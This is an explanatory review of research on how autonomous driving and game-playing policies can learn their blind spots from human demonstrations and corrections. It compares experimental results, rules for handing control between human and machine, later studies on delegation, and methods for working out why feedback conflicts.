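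### What happened when the policy could ask for help

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the kinds of feedback by F1-score, which measures how well the map classifies blind spots. Because the map is meant to stop the policy from acting on its own where it shouldn't, they also compared the reward the policy earned when it could ask for help in flagged states.

The table below shows the results in Flappy Bird with the lenient supervisor. The last column shows what share of the gap between never asking and always asking each map closed.

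| Map learned from | Reward | Asked for help | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map, never asks | −316.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Demonstrations with review | −373.5 | 5% | none |
| Demonstrations without review | −186.5 | 23% | 39% |
| Corrections | −125.4 | 14% | 58% |
| No map, always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 100% |

Corrections did best here, and with fewer questions than demonstrations without review. They let the bird close 58% of the gap by asking 14% of the time, which is a good result. But its reward of −125 is still worse than a single 100-point penalty, so it must still have been flying high at copper pipes. A map of this quality would not make a car safe.

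The map from reviewed demonstrations did worse than no map. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the map did poorly because the supervisor had judged the policy's actions acceptable in the opening states, where the demonstrations showed the bird flying low. The policy therefore acted without help there, and the bird flew up into the danger.

With the strict supervisor, the review did no such harm. Demonstrations closed 51% of the gap with review and 36% without it, while corrections closed 52%. With the two better maps, the car asked 25% and 21% of the time, more often than it did with corrections from the lenient supervisor.

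### Why a poor map could earn more points

In Catcher with the lenient supervisor, the policy earned more reward with the map from unreviewed demonstrations than with the map from corrections, even though the corrections map had almost twice the F1-score. The demonstrations map also led to more requests for help.

The explanation is which states each kind of feedback labels. A good player moves away from bad fruit early, so demonstrations contain many states far from bad fruit and almost none close to it. When the player moves away in those distant states and the policy would have moved closer, the software records a mismatch. The map then flags the state, even if the policy's action would have been acceptable for a little longer. Later, the policy asks for help at the same distance, and the supervisor tells it to move away. The map has no useful information about states closer to the fruit,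 but the policy rarely reaches them.

An ambulance on a real road could produce the same pattern. Suppose a demonstrator pulls over while the ambulance is still far behind, and the policy would have driven on. The mismatch becomes a warning, and the car then requests help whenever a large white vehicle is at that distance. But if the supervisor reviews the mismatch, they may decide that driving on was still acceptable. That removes the warning, and the car drives on until the ambulance is right behind it, a situation that no demonstration has labeled.

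A more accurate label can therefore make the car less safe. The needless warnings compensated for a gap in the data, and the review removed them without filling the gap.

The games' scoring also favours a cautious map. The policy loses no points for a false alarm, because questions are free of penalty and the supervisor always answers at once with the best action. On a road, a false alarm could mean an unnecessary stop in traffic or a call to a remote operator who is busy with another car. A lower threshold would make the map built from corrections somewhat more cautious too.

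Unlike over-cautious demonstrations, corrections let the policy move the paddle closer to bad fruit than a good player would, but the supervisor steers the paddle away before it reaches the most dangerous area. When a game happened to begin near that area, the map had no data to draw on, and the policy did not send a request for help.

### Carrying disapproval forward

To test whether steering away caused the problem, Ramakrishnan and colleagues collected feedback without it. The supervisor still judged every action in Catcher, but let the policy go ahead with the bad ones. Both the map and the reward improved a great deal. The experiment isolates the cause, but nobody could collect data this way on a road, since the car would have to drive into a danger to get a label for it.

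They addressed this by predicting where the policy would have gone without the supervisor's intervention. The software uses the corrections to learn a transition model, which estimates the next observation from the current one and the action taken. For each intervention, it then follows the policy's likely path for a few steps and labels the predicted observations as unacceptable too. In Catcher, this safe method earned about as much reward as letting the policy make its mistakes. In Flappy Bird, the original corrections had left the policy well short of the best possible reward, and this method brought it closer.

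Extending labels to nearby observations can cause false alarms. If a supervisor brakes for a hidden hazard just before a crossing, the software may also apply the label to the empty road on the other side, where the policy's action is fine. If the aggregation algorithm treats predicted labels like real interventions, one bad prediction is enough to permanently mark a safe observation as unsafe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest weakening the label with distance when it is extended over a longer path. They accept a little over-prediction in exchange for a more cautious policy.

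The transition model learns from games in which the supervisor kept the policy away from danger, so it has the fewest examples of dangerous situations, where its predictions matter most. This hardly matters in Catcher, because the fruit falls straight down at a constant speed, but traffic is much less predictable.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) tested a related idea in a driving simulator. Their method trains a driving policy rather than mapping its blind spots, but it also extends each intervention to states the car never reached. The software predicts the car's path over the next second, in ten steps, assuming the car keeps repeating its current action. If the supervisor intervenes, the software records the supervisor's action as better than the policy's, both in the current state and in the first few predicted states.

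The best distance was four steps, or 0.4 seconds. The policy improved as the distance increased from two steps to four, because the labels covered more of the risky states. Beyond four steps the benefit shrank, and eventually the policy got worse, because the correction that suited the original moment no longer suited the imagined one. Cai and colleagues also derive a bound on the policy's shortfall that depends on two errors. Looking further ahead reduces the first, which is the mismatch between the labelled states and those the policy will visit, but increases the second, which is the error in the labels.

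Cai and colleagues also measured how much the extra labels helped. With a trained program as the supervisor, the policy reached its destination in 81% of test drives, compared with 42% when they left out the predicted states and used only the supervisor's own actions. The success rate was 78% when they replaced the full simulator with a simple physics model that assumed all other traffic stood still. That is encouraging for real cars, which have no perfect simulator, though they did not test a real car.

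### Combining demonstrations and corrections

Demonstrations are often easier to collect, and a developer may already have many. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore tested whether a short session of corrections could fill the gaps that demonstrations leave. They started with 250 labels from demonstrations in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, then added increasing numbers of corrections.

In Catcher, the F1-score on labelled observations rose considerably, and the policy earned much more reward with the combined data than with demonstrations alone. Reward also improved in Flappy Bird. The Catcher reward test included correction labels carried forward to predicted states, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the corrections alone.

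Still, combining corrections with demonstrations makes sense given how each fails. Corrections add states that a good driver would never enter, and reviewing the same demonstrations again cannot add those states.

### Imperfect demonstrations and half-trained policies

In Catcher, varied demonstrations raised the model's area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well it ranks observations by risk, from 0.6 to 0.96. But they lowered the reward from 44.9 to −9.7 because the estimated prior was too low. This problem did not show up in the AUC because the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

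Ramakrishnan and colleagues had assumed that the policy had learned everything it could from the simulator. To test their method without this assumption, they stopped training early and repeated the test with a supervisor who always demonstrated the best action. The half-trained policy chose worse actions even in safe situations. As a result, many safe observations had only mismatches, and the algorithm marked them as blind spots. Only 38.8% of its classifications were correct. But the policy then asked for help 51.2% of the time and earned a reward of 53.9, the highest of the four combinations tested.

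Part of that reward comes from how the game works. A fully trained policy always moves towards the fruit, even when the fruit is bad. A half-trained policy sometimes stands still or moves the wrong way, which is better in that case, so it would have lost fewer points even without a map.

When both the demonstrations and the policy were imperfect, 94.4% of the classifications were correct, compared with 47.7% under the original assumptions. The reward fell from 44.9 to 17.7, although the policy also asked much less often, 9.0% of the time compared with 28.8%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write in their abstract that relaxing the two assumptions "helped our models to perform better", which is true of the classifications but not of the reward.

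Their explanation of the half-trained policy's role doesn't fit this case either. They argue that it raises the estimated share of blind spots, so the policy asks more often and earns more. With varied demonstrations, the half-trained policy did earn more than the fully trained one (17.7 against −9.7), but it asked less often (9.0% of the time against 15.4%). It more likely earned more because it did less damage when acting by itself.

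### What changes when people give the feedback

The simulated supervisor judged actions equally well whether it was driving, watching or reviewing, but people may not. In one common way of correcting robots, a person reviews what the robot did and supplies the right action for each moment. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) notes that the person often does this without observing the effect of the suggested action. To illustrate the difficulty, it included a pilot study in which ten people taught a robot to separate one object from others, both by demonstration and by labelling afterwards. According to *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), Laskey and colleagues showed in 2017 that such labelling can introduce errors, so a robot can learn more from demonstrations.

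That finding is a stronger argument against labelling after the fact than against stepping in while the car drives. It also raises a doubt about reviewed demonstrations, because the reviewer has to judge an action the car never took. For example, a safety driver who pulled over for an ambulance would have to imagine what would have happened if the car had kept going.

Live corrections worked much better than demonstrations in the driving simulator Cai and colleagues used, this time with a real person supervising. The person drove for 20,000 steps to provide demonstrations, but a policy that copied them never reached its destination in the tests. With the predictive method, the person controlled the car for only 2,900 of 10,000 steps, and the resulting policy succeeded in 76% of test drives. The person could see the car's predicted path on the screen, which made it easier to step in early.

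How the software interpreted the corrections mattered at least as much. Other methods that learned from a real person's live interventions succeeded in between 1% and 46% of test drives. The method with the lowest score treats the absence of an intervention as approval, and it also failed on Zhu and colleagues' simulated highway. These results suggest that people can give useful live corrections, but all the figures measure how well a policy learned to drive, not whether the corrections would produce a good map of blind spots.

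Delay reduces the value of corrections too. Zhu and colleagues tested this separately on a simulated humanoid robot, using a simulated supervisor because people found the robot too hard to control. They trained policies on equal amounts of data from interventions with early, average and late timing, and the mean rewards were 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343. The robot learned from late interventions how to recover from a serious error, but it learned less about how to avoid one.

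A late intervention might help map blind spots because the car gets closer to the danger before the supervisor takes over, so the labels cover more of the area that early corrections miss. But the original mistake would still be recorded as approved.

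## Does the method work on a driving task?

In a 2019 study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested blind-spot models on a simulated three-lane highway. A pair of models decided at each moment whether the driving policy or a simulated human should control the car. The car earned almost as much reward as it would have with the best possible hand-offs, and much more than either the policy or the human earned alone.

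However, this result came from a different method, which has no Dawid-Skene step, so it does not show that combining conflicting labels works on a road. The 2019 method assumes that the car can sense ambulances but has learned to ignore them, and it uses a human's driving to look for the features the car ignores. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assumed in 2018 that the supervisor is always right, but the 2019 method does not. Its simulated human has blind spots too and can make random mistakes.

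### The highway and its two drivers

The policy's simulator had cars and trucks but no ambulances. The human demonstrated driving on roads that had ambulances, but kept mainly to roads without large vehicles. Both then drove in the "real world", a third simulation that could contain cars, trucks and ambulances. The policy's blind spots were states with ambulances nearby, and the human's were states with trucks nearby.

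At each step, the car could move left, move right or stay in its lane. It had 106 inputs, each on or off. Five gave the car's lane, 81 described the nearest cars, trucks and ambulances, and 20 described trees.

### Finding the features the policy ignores

The first step is to work out which inputs the human pays attention to. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do this by training a model to imitate the demonstrations, which is called behaviour cloning. They use logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and predicts the human's action from the weighted sum. Inputs with a weight of zero drop out, and the tree inputs should be among them, because the human drives the same way whatever colour the trees are.

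Some of the remaining inputs only duplicate information the policy already has. For example, a car may measure the distance to the vehicle ahead with a proximity sensor. The human's braking also correlates with the output of a camera-based vehicle detector. If the software treated the camera input as missing, it might flag a blind spot whenever the car is behind another vehicle.

To remove such duplicates, the software trains a model to predict the human's actions from all the inputs that the policy or the human seems to use, and measures its accuracy. It then retrains the model without each candidate missing feature in turn. If the best of these reduced models is no less accurate than the original, the software removes the feature that model left out. It repeats this until any removal would lower the accuracy. The remaining candidates are the missing features, which on the highway should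 be ambulance inputs.

When removing any one of several features works equally well, the software picks one at random and could discard the wrong one. Suppose every ambulance in the demonstrations appeared near a hospital. "Ambulance" and "hospital" would then predict the human's actions equally well, and the software may keep only "hospital". The car would hand over control on a street outside a hospital even when no ambulance was there, and would fail to hand over for an ambulance on the motorway. More demonstrations would help only if some showed ambulances away from hospitals.

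### Labelling the blind spots of both drivers

The second step is to label states as blind spots for the policy or for the human. In the simulator, Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the policy drives optimally, so any costly departure from its choice is the human's mistake. The policy has learned the expected total reward, $Q(s,a)$, of each action there. If $\hat\pi_h$ is the imitation of the human and $\varepsilon$ is again a tolerance, a simulator state counts as a human blind spot when

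$$Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,\hat\pi_h(s))>\varepsilon.$$

The demonstrations come without rewards, so the software cannot calculate which driver chose better. It checks for missing features instead:

| Source of the state | Finding | Policy | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Human's predicted action is about as good | Safe | Safe |
| Simulator | Human's predicted action is much worse | Safe | Blind spot |
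| Demonstrations | Actions match | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrations | Actions differ, missing feature present | Blind spot | Safe |
| Demonstrations | Actions differ, no missing feature present | Safe | Blind spot |

When the human moved aside but the policy would have stayed in its lane, the software attributes the error to the policy if an ambulance was nearby and to the human if there was none.

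Blaming the human for random mistakes keeps the models from giving the human control too often. Suppose the human departs from the best action 20% of the time on an ordinary stretch of road, where the policy drives perfectly. If the models ignored those mistakes, they would rate the human and the policy as equally good there.

The evidence for the human's blind spots in the simulator is weaker. If the demonstrations contain few trucks, the policy that imitates the human can learn little about how the human reacts to them, so its bad choices near trucks may come from the lack of data rather than the human's driving. This made no difference in the experiment, because the simulated human was in fact weak near trucks. But if a safety driver recorded demonstrations only in a town without trams, the method might label them blind to trams even if they handle trams well.

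### Estimating how common blind spots are

Ramakrishnan and colleagues train two random forests on these labels, one for the policy's blind spots and one for the human's. There is much more simulator data than demonstration data, so pooling the two would distort the result. For example, if 20% of 100,000 simulator states were human blind spots and 10% of 1,000 demonstration states were policy blind spots, the pooled data would contain at least 20,000 human blind spots and only 100 policy blind spots. The forests would then hardly ever predict a policy blind spot.

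The remedy is to estimate what share of real-world states falls into each of three groups: policy blind spots ($\alpha_p$), human blind spots ($\alpha_h$) and states where both can drive safely ($\alpha_n$). Let $x$ be the share of simulator states with a human blind-spot label, and $y$ the share of demonstration states with a policy blind-spot label. Then

$$x=\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h+\alpha_n},\qquad y=\frac{\alpha_p}{\alpha_p+\alpha_n},\qquad \alpha_p+\alpha_h+\alpha_n=1.$$

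The first equation treats the simulator as a mixture of safe states and human blind spots, with no policy blind spots. The second treats the demonstrations as a mixture of safe states and policy blind spots.

With $x=0.2$ and $y=0.1$, as in the example, the first equation gives $\alpha_h=\alpha_n/4$ and the second gives $\alpha_p=\alpha_n/9$. The three shares sum to one, so $\alpha_n(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19)=1$. Both drivers are therefore safe in about 73% of states, the human has a blind spot in 18%, and the policy has one in 8%. The software oversamples the labelled data to match these proportions before it trains the forests.

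The estimate is right only if each data set contains blind spots in the same proportion to safe states as the real road does. Developers who wanted to learn about ambulances would naturally collect demonstrations with many of them. If that raised $y$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the equations would estimate that 44% of states are policy blind spots, even though the road had not changed.

### How well the hand-offs worked

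On the highway, one forest gives a blind-spot probability for the policy and the other gives one for the human. The driver with the lower probability takes control, and the policy drives if the two are equal. The policy's probability should be higher near an ambulance, so the human drives there. The policy drives near a truck, where the human's probability should be higher.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared this rule with the policy alone, the human alone and an "optimal hand-off". For the optimal hand-off, they trained another learner in the "real world", where it could try both drivers and receive the rewards. The blind-spot models learned beforehand, using only the simulator and the demonstrations.

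As the researchers varied the share of policy blind spots, handing off control based on the models earned close to the optimal reward, and either driver alone earned less. The paper plots the rewards but doesn't list their values, so this comparison is approximate. All the rewards fell as ambulances became more common, because the car was sometimes in a position where neither driver had a safe move.

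This result is better than the one in Flappy Bird, probably because the highway inputs include ambulances, so the forest can detect the danger directly and not only through associated features.

When the researchers made the human err at random, the blind-spot models lost less reward than the alternatives and ended up earning more reward than the "optimal" hand-off. The optimal hand-off had learned with a human who made no random errors, so it gave the less reliable human too much control.

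Ramakrishnan and colleagues credit this to the rule that attributes unexplained disagreements to human error. But their formula compares the policy with the imitation of the human, not with the human's recorded action. An imitation that predicts the most common action would leave out many random mistakes, so the rule would not count them. The mistakes may instead have affected the result indirectly, by making the imitation less accurate.

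### The tree-colour test

Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked whether feature selection mattered by skipping it in the test where trees were green in the simulator and red outside it. When the blind-spot models received every input, the human drove all the time, and the car earned only as much as the human did alone.

The labelling rule helps explain this. Every demonstration contained red trees, so a feature was apparently missing in every disagreement, and the software attributed the disagreement to the policy. In the simulator, where the policy was always safe, the trees were green. The random forest could therefore learn to associate red trees with the policy's mistakes, and red trees were everywhere in the "real world".

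With feature selection, the car came close to the optimal hand-off once it had enough demonstrations. Having only a few is riskier because a tree input can match the human's actions by chance. The test was also fairly easy because tree colour had nothing to do with how the human drove. An input such as a hospital would be harder to rule out if it often appeared alongside ambulances.

### What the highway left out

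In the highway study, the car already had an input for ambulances, and the method had to learn that this input mattered. On a real car, developers would have to build an ambulance detector before they knew that ambulances were a problem, or at least have another feature that correlates with them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a noisy feature that predicts 30% of ambulances. The car could learn to hand over control in those states, but it would need another feature for the remaining 70%. For policies that learn from raw images, they suggest building a library of features from trained neural networks, but they leave this to future work.

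The method also requires the human's decisions to depend on things the car can sense. *IGDrivSim* (2024) uses recordings of real human driving and restricts what a simulated car can observe, so the car lacks information the human driver had. Policies that learned only by imitation struggled to drive well under these conditions. A policy that cannot reproduce the human's driving also provides poor evidence of which features the human was using.

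The highway experiment used a simulated human driver who could take control immediately and whose weakness had an obvious cause, a nearby truck. A real driver may be distracted on an empty road, and the car could not detect this from its view of the road. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) simulates a distracted driver, but as someone who fails to notice any other vehicle. Software can learn to avoid giving such a driver control without learning to detect when a normally attentive person has looked away.

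The hand-off rule does not account for the burden of interrupting someone. If the policy's blind-spot probability were 2% and the human's 1%, the human would have to take over, even though the policy was very probably safe. A rule that accounted for this burden could leave the policy in control.

The rule has a more serious problem when both drivers are likely to fail. If the policy has a 95% chance of failing and the human has a 90% chance, the rule chooses the human. Ramakrishnan and colleagues excluded such joint blind spots, and their three equations have no term for them. Yet neither driver had much preparation for an ambulance beside a truck, because the policy trained without ambulances and the human mostly without trucks. Similarly, in the study's version of Catcher, the policy had encountered red and blue fruit of only one size, and the human had encountered only blue fruit, in two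 sizes, so a large red fruit would have been unfamiliar to both.

The highway results also report reward and how often the policy drove, but not how many dangerous states the models missed. The average reward can be high despite a few misses if they are rare or if the other driver would have done no better. In a real car, those misses would matter more than the average reward.

### What the press reported

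In a press release that Robohub carried on 25 January 2019, MIT CSAIL presented the research as a way to make driverless cars safer. The release covers the 2018 and 2019 papers but mentions only the video game tests, not the highway driving test. It describes a human monitoring the system "as it acts in the real world", although the experiments simulated both the human and the world.

The release described the next step as combining the model with the usual training and testing of autonomous cars and robots. Two news reports made this sound more definite. Smart Cities Dive wrote that the model "will be incorporated into driverless car training", and Digital Trends' *Finding the ‘blind spots’ in autonomous vehicle artificial intelligence* described the next step as tests in real vehicles. The News Minute kept the release's wording about the next step but opened by placing the blind spots "in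 self-driving cars". All three mentioned that the tests so far had used video games, but a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the researchers had found blind spots in an actual self-driving car.

### Later work on handing over control

No published study appears to have replicated the 2019 study with a camera-based or end-to-end driving policy, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into a driving path. The closest later studies teach software when to switch drivers, but the software learns from the consequences of its choices, not from demonstrations.

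*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) also simulated a three-lane road. The machine driver had trained on drives that began without other cars, and the simulated human chose lanes using a noisy estimate of the danger ahead. The software learned to let the machine drive in light traffic and the human in heavy traffic. Unlike the 2019 rule, it could also take into account how often control switched and how much of the human's time it used. But it learned over thousands of short drives in the environment where it would operate, and it hit obstacles there while learning, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues wanted to find the blind spots before such collisions happened.

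*Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) added image inputs. Its manager, a neural network that chooses the driver, receives two overhead pictures of a junction, one showing what the human can sense and the other what the automated system can sense. The manager gets a single reward at the end of each drive, based mainly on whether the car reached its destination or crashed. In one test, the automated system could not detect vehicles of a particular colour, a fault similar to the ambulance problem. The manager learned to choose the human in those cases, and in all the tests it avoided the collisions that a better choice of driver could prevent.

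However, the cars followed fixed routes and could only change speed. The simulator also already contained each fault the manager had to learn about, whereas the 2019 simulator lacked ambulances. Fuchs and colleagues included situations in which both drivers fail, but the manager could only choose between them, so it could not prevent the crash.

The highway experiment would be worth repeating on recent camera-based policies, because they can also fail to act on what they perceive. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested driving models that combine vision, language and reasoning. Across 24 reconstructed scenes, adding a hazard raised the share of runs with a front collision from about one in four to about four in five. If a model holds information about the hazard that doesn't affect its driving, a separate classifier might be able to use that information to raise a warning.

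Suitable human feedback also exists. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses 11,162 recordings of human takeovers from roads in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The recordings include the sensor data, the model's planned path and the human's correction, which is enough to compare the model's actions with the human's. The paper uses them to retrain the driving model, not to train a blind-spot model.

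## What causes conflicting feedback, and can the missing information be found?

In the highway study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues attributed disagreements between the human and the policy either to a feature the policy lacked or to a human mistake. Feedback can also conflict because several actions are acceptable or because supervisors have different standards. All four causes can produce the same labels, but only a missing feature means that the car's representation of the road leaves out information it needs.

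Suppose a car's policy is to overtake when it comes up behind a stopped van. In ten such encounters, the car observes the same thing, a stationary van ahead and no oncoming traffic. But six of the encounters are labeled 0 and four are labeled 1.

| Cause | What happened in the four encounters labelled 1 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | The van had stopped at a pedestrian crossing, which the policy's input does not include | Add crossings to the input, or flag the observation |
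| Several acceptable actions | The supervisor was driving and chose to wait, though overtaking would have been fine | Accept both actions |
| Mistaken or late response | The car approached too fast, and the supervisor reacted only when it began to overtake | Move the label back to the approach |
| Different standards | Another supervisor was in the car, who wants more space between the car and the van | Agree on a standard |

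The wrong remedy can be dangerous. If engineers mistake the crossing for a free choice and accept both actions, they allow the car to overtake a van that has stopped for a pedestrian. If they instead mistake a free choice for missing information, they look for a feature that doesn't exist, while the car asks for help behind every stopped van.

### What the labels can reveal

Engineers can rule out some causes by recording more information with each label. If the supervisor judges the policy's action directly, choosing a different but equally acceptable action no longer counts as disapproval. If the log includes the supervisor's name, engineers can check whether each person is consistent. A recording of the seconds before an intervention may show that the supervisor was objecting to something earlier.

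Telling a missing feature from a wrong label is harder. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (2016) uses two examples to show that it is impossible in general. One is labeled 1 and the other 0. The correct label may be 1 for both, which would make the 0 a mistake, or the two may differ in a feature that the data does not include. Both explanations fit the labels perfectly.

Counting the labels helps identify the cause when the conflict is frequent. A supervisor who makes random mistakes 5% of the time would give four or more wrong labels out of ten only about once in a thousand sets of ten, so random mistakes are a poor explanation for the conflict in the van example. But the same supervisor would give at least one wrong label in 40% of such sets, so a single intervention among ten labels could as easily be a mistake as a response to the first ambulance.

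The 2016 paper proposes letting a person decide after software has found the smallest set of labelled examples that still produces the error. For the van, that set might be two recordings, one with an approval and one with an intervention. Anyone who watched them side by side would probably notice the crossing, if the cameras had captured it.

### Unfamiliar states and ambiguous states

Some methods let the car itself look for conflict. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) used a human teacher's demonstrations to teach a simulated car to drive. At each decision, the car either acts or pauses to ask for a demonstration. It has two different reasons for asking.

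A state is unfamiliar if it is far from any state the teacher has demonstrated. The software measures the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, and the car asks for help if that distance is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations.

A state is ambiguous if the teacher has taken different actions in similar states, so the classifier that serves as the policy cannot choose between them with confidence. The car asks for help when the classifier's confidence is at or below a threshold. The software sets a separate threshold for each boundary between actions by testing the classifier on held-back demonstrations and averaging its confidence on those it gets wrong.

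The car needs both tests because confidence does not always fall with distance from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where there are no demonstrations.

The stopped van would pass the distance test but fail the confidence test, so the car would ask for help. But the method does not identify what caused the conflict. Chernova and Veloso mention inconsistent teachers, noisy sensors and differences between what the teacher and the car can sense, and the car responds to all of them by asking for another demonstration. Another demonstration helps if the classifier has too few examples near a boundary. If the crossing is missing from the input, it only adds to the conflict, so the car will keep asking.

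In the test, the car drove at a fixed 60 mph on a highway with slower traffic. It could stay in its lane or move one lane to either side, and it sensed its own lane and the distance, with some noise, to the nearest car in each of three lanes. Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing what to demonstrate:

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations used | Time spent in contact with another car |
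|---|---|---|
| Teacher, anticipating what the car needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Car, with one confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Car, with several thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Car with several thresholds, and teacher correcting mistakes | 703 | 0% |

The car chose demonstrations more efficiently than the teacher did, but it still hit other cars, usually because it merged too close to them. It made these mistakes with high confidence, and they disappeared only when the teacher could correct them. With corrections alone, the car had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 when it could also ask for help. One of the two researchers was the only teacher, so the test could not show what happens when supervisors disagree.

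The method also allows for a slightly late correction from the teacher by attaching it to the state in which the car chose its last action, instead of the state the car has reached by then. This would not help if the mistake was several decisions old. In the test with corrections alone, Chernova and Veloso also slowed the simulator from five frames per second to two so that the teacher could respond accurately, but traffic on a real road can't be slowed this way.

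Feedback can also conflict when more than one action is acceptable. If there is an obstacle straight ahead and space on both sides, a teacher may go left one time and right the next. The car then keeps requesting the teacher's help in a situation where it is very unlikely to go wrong. Chernova and Veloso (2008) had already proposed an algorithm that finds regions with conflicting demonstrations and makes the choice between the actions an explicit part of the policy.

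This remedy suits the obstacle but not the crossing, where the demonstrations also conflict. The demonstrations alone do not show whether the teacher was choosing freely or reacting to something the car could not sense. A supervisor could settle this by judging the action they did not take.

### Searching for the missing feature

Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working with Nissan researchers, treat unpredictable feedback as a clue that the robot may be missing information. Their robots are "competence-aware systems", which plan how much human help to use for each action. The robot can act alone, act while a human watches and overrides if necessary, get approval beforehand, or have a human do the task. It learns to predict how the human will respond at each level of help, then chooses the level with the lowest expected cost.

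Suppose a robot has asked many times to open a closed door, and the human has approved half the time. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a sign that the human is using a feature the robot is not. Once the robot accounts for the door's size, the conflict disappears, because the human approves opening every light door and refuses every heavy one.

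The method looks for states in which the robot cannot predict the human's response to at least one action. If $\lambda(\sigma\mid s,a)$ is the estimated probability of response $\sigma$ to action $a$ in state $s$, the state is "indiscriminate" when

$$\lambda(\sigma\mid s,a)\le 1-\delta \quad\text{for every response } \sigma .$$

The tolerance $\delta$ must be larger than the share of responses in which the human is simply inconsistent, or ordinary mistakes would trigger a search. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, adds a software check that there are enough labels to make chance an unlikely explanation for the conflict.

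It then ranks the features that the robot can sense but does not use by how much they reveal about the human's responses. For each promising candidate, it trains a new model of those responses and tests it on a held-out quarter of the data. It measures the fit with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. It adds the best candidate to the robot's model if the score is above 0.5 and at least 0.05 higher than the existing score. The search can then start again with another indiscriminate state.

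The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that delivers packages on a campus. At first, the robot used only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated human's responses also depended on visibility, the number of pedestrians, the size of each door and how it opened. They were random 5% of the time. To make the search harder, the researchers added misleading features. In one building, for example, the colour of a door always matched its size.

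Over 200 deliveries, the robot found the four features it needed and ignored the misleading ones. It had no sensor for the number of pedestrians, so it used the time of day. By the end, it chose the best level of human help in almost 100% of states. A robot that could not add features stayed near its starting level of about 93%, which was high only because most places on the campus had no door or crosswalk. The robot that could add features also needed less and less feedback, while the other kept asking at the same rate.

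The search for missing information depends on varied experience. In the 2020 test, a robot that always made the same delivery never found the missing crosswalk feature because it used only one crosswalk. A test car that passed the same stopped van on the same street every morning would have the same problem.

Both papers set $\delta$ to 0.95. As printed, this means a state counts as indiscriminate only if no response has a probability above 5%. With four possible responses, at least one must have a probability of 25% or more, so no state could qualify. The researchers probably meant that the robot had to be about 95% confident.

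Basich and colleagues also prove that the search eventually leaves no indiscriminate states. The proof assumes, among other things, that the robot keeps encountering every state and has access to every feature the human uses. If the human reacts to something the robot cannot sense, the guarantee no longer applies.

Another limitation is that the method finds frequent conflicts, such as the van's, but would miss rare blind spots. If an ambulance appears in one of a thousand encounters, and the supervisor intervenes only in that one, the model predicts approval with 99.9% confidence, and the search for missing information never begins. Yet that one intervention, if correct, is enough to meet the definition of a blind spot.

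*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) tests the basic model in driving domains, but the feature-search results given here come from the delivery robot.

### Working out what a driver cannot see

An engineer who reviews a drive afterwards may have information the car lacked, for example from a detailed map or better sensors. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) uses this extra information to infer which features a driver, human or machine, cannot observe. Its Generative Error Model separates mistakes caused by these hidden features from all other mistakes, which it treats as noise.

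The model assumes that the driver fills in the hidden features with a guess, then usually takes the best action for the situation as the driver imagines it. With probability $\eta$, the driver acts at random instead. Let $b$ be a list that marks each feature as visible or hidden, $s_i$ the true state at moment $i$, $a_i$ the driver's action and $\hat s$ the state the driver imagines. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of each explanation given the record $D$ is

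$$P(b,\eta\mid D)\ \propto\ P(b)\,P(\eta)\prod_i\sum_{\hat s}P(\hat s\mid s_i,b)\;\pi^{*}(a_i\mid\hat s,\eta),$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy with noise $\eta$ added.

Mistakes caused by a hidden feature tend to cluster, while noise scatters them. Suppose a driver encounters ten stopped vans and should wait behind the five at crossings and overtake the other five, but overtakes all ten. If the driver cannot see crossings, assumes there are none and acts at random 1% of the time, the probability of this record is about 95%. If the driver can see crossings, five of the actions must have been slips. Even if the driver acts at random 40% of the time, the most that Ramakrishnan and colleagues allow, the probability is only about 0.01%. The record is therefore about 9,000 times more likely if the crossings are hidden from the driver.

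Now suppose the driver makes two mistakes at the crossings and two elsewhere. The evidence then favours a driver who can see crossings, but only by four to one. With this much noise, ten encounters are not enough to be sure.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tested the model on a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not tell the colours apart. After 100 observations, the model gave a 70% probability to the correct answer, that only colour was hidden. It was worse at estimating the noise, giving 40% as the most likely value when the true figure was 10%. The model still needed the noise term, because when the agent acted at random 30% of the time and the researchers fixed the noise at 1%, the model inferred additional blind spots from the random actions.

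In the second test, people prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where they could not tell the salt from the sugar. About 24% of their actions were mistakes, and less than a third of those mistakes involved salt or sugar. The model correctly identified the two ingredients people could not tell apart about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. This is good evidence that the method picks up a real signal, but an engineer who followed its first answer would usually be wrong.

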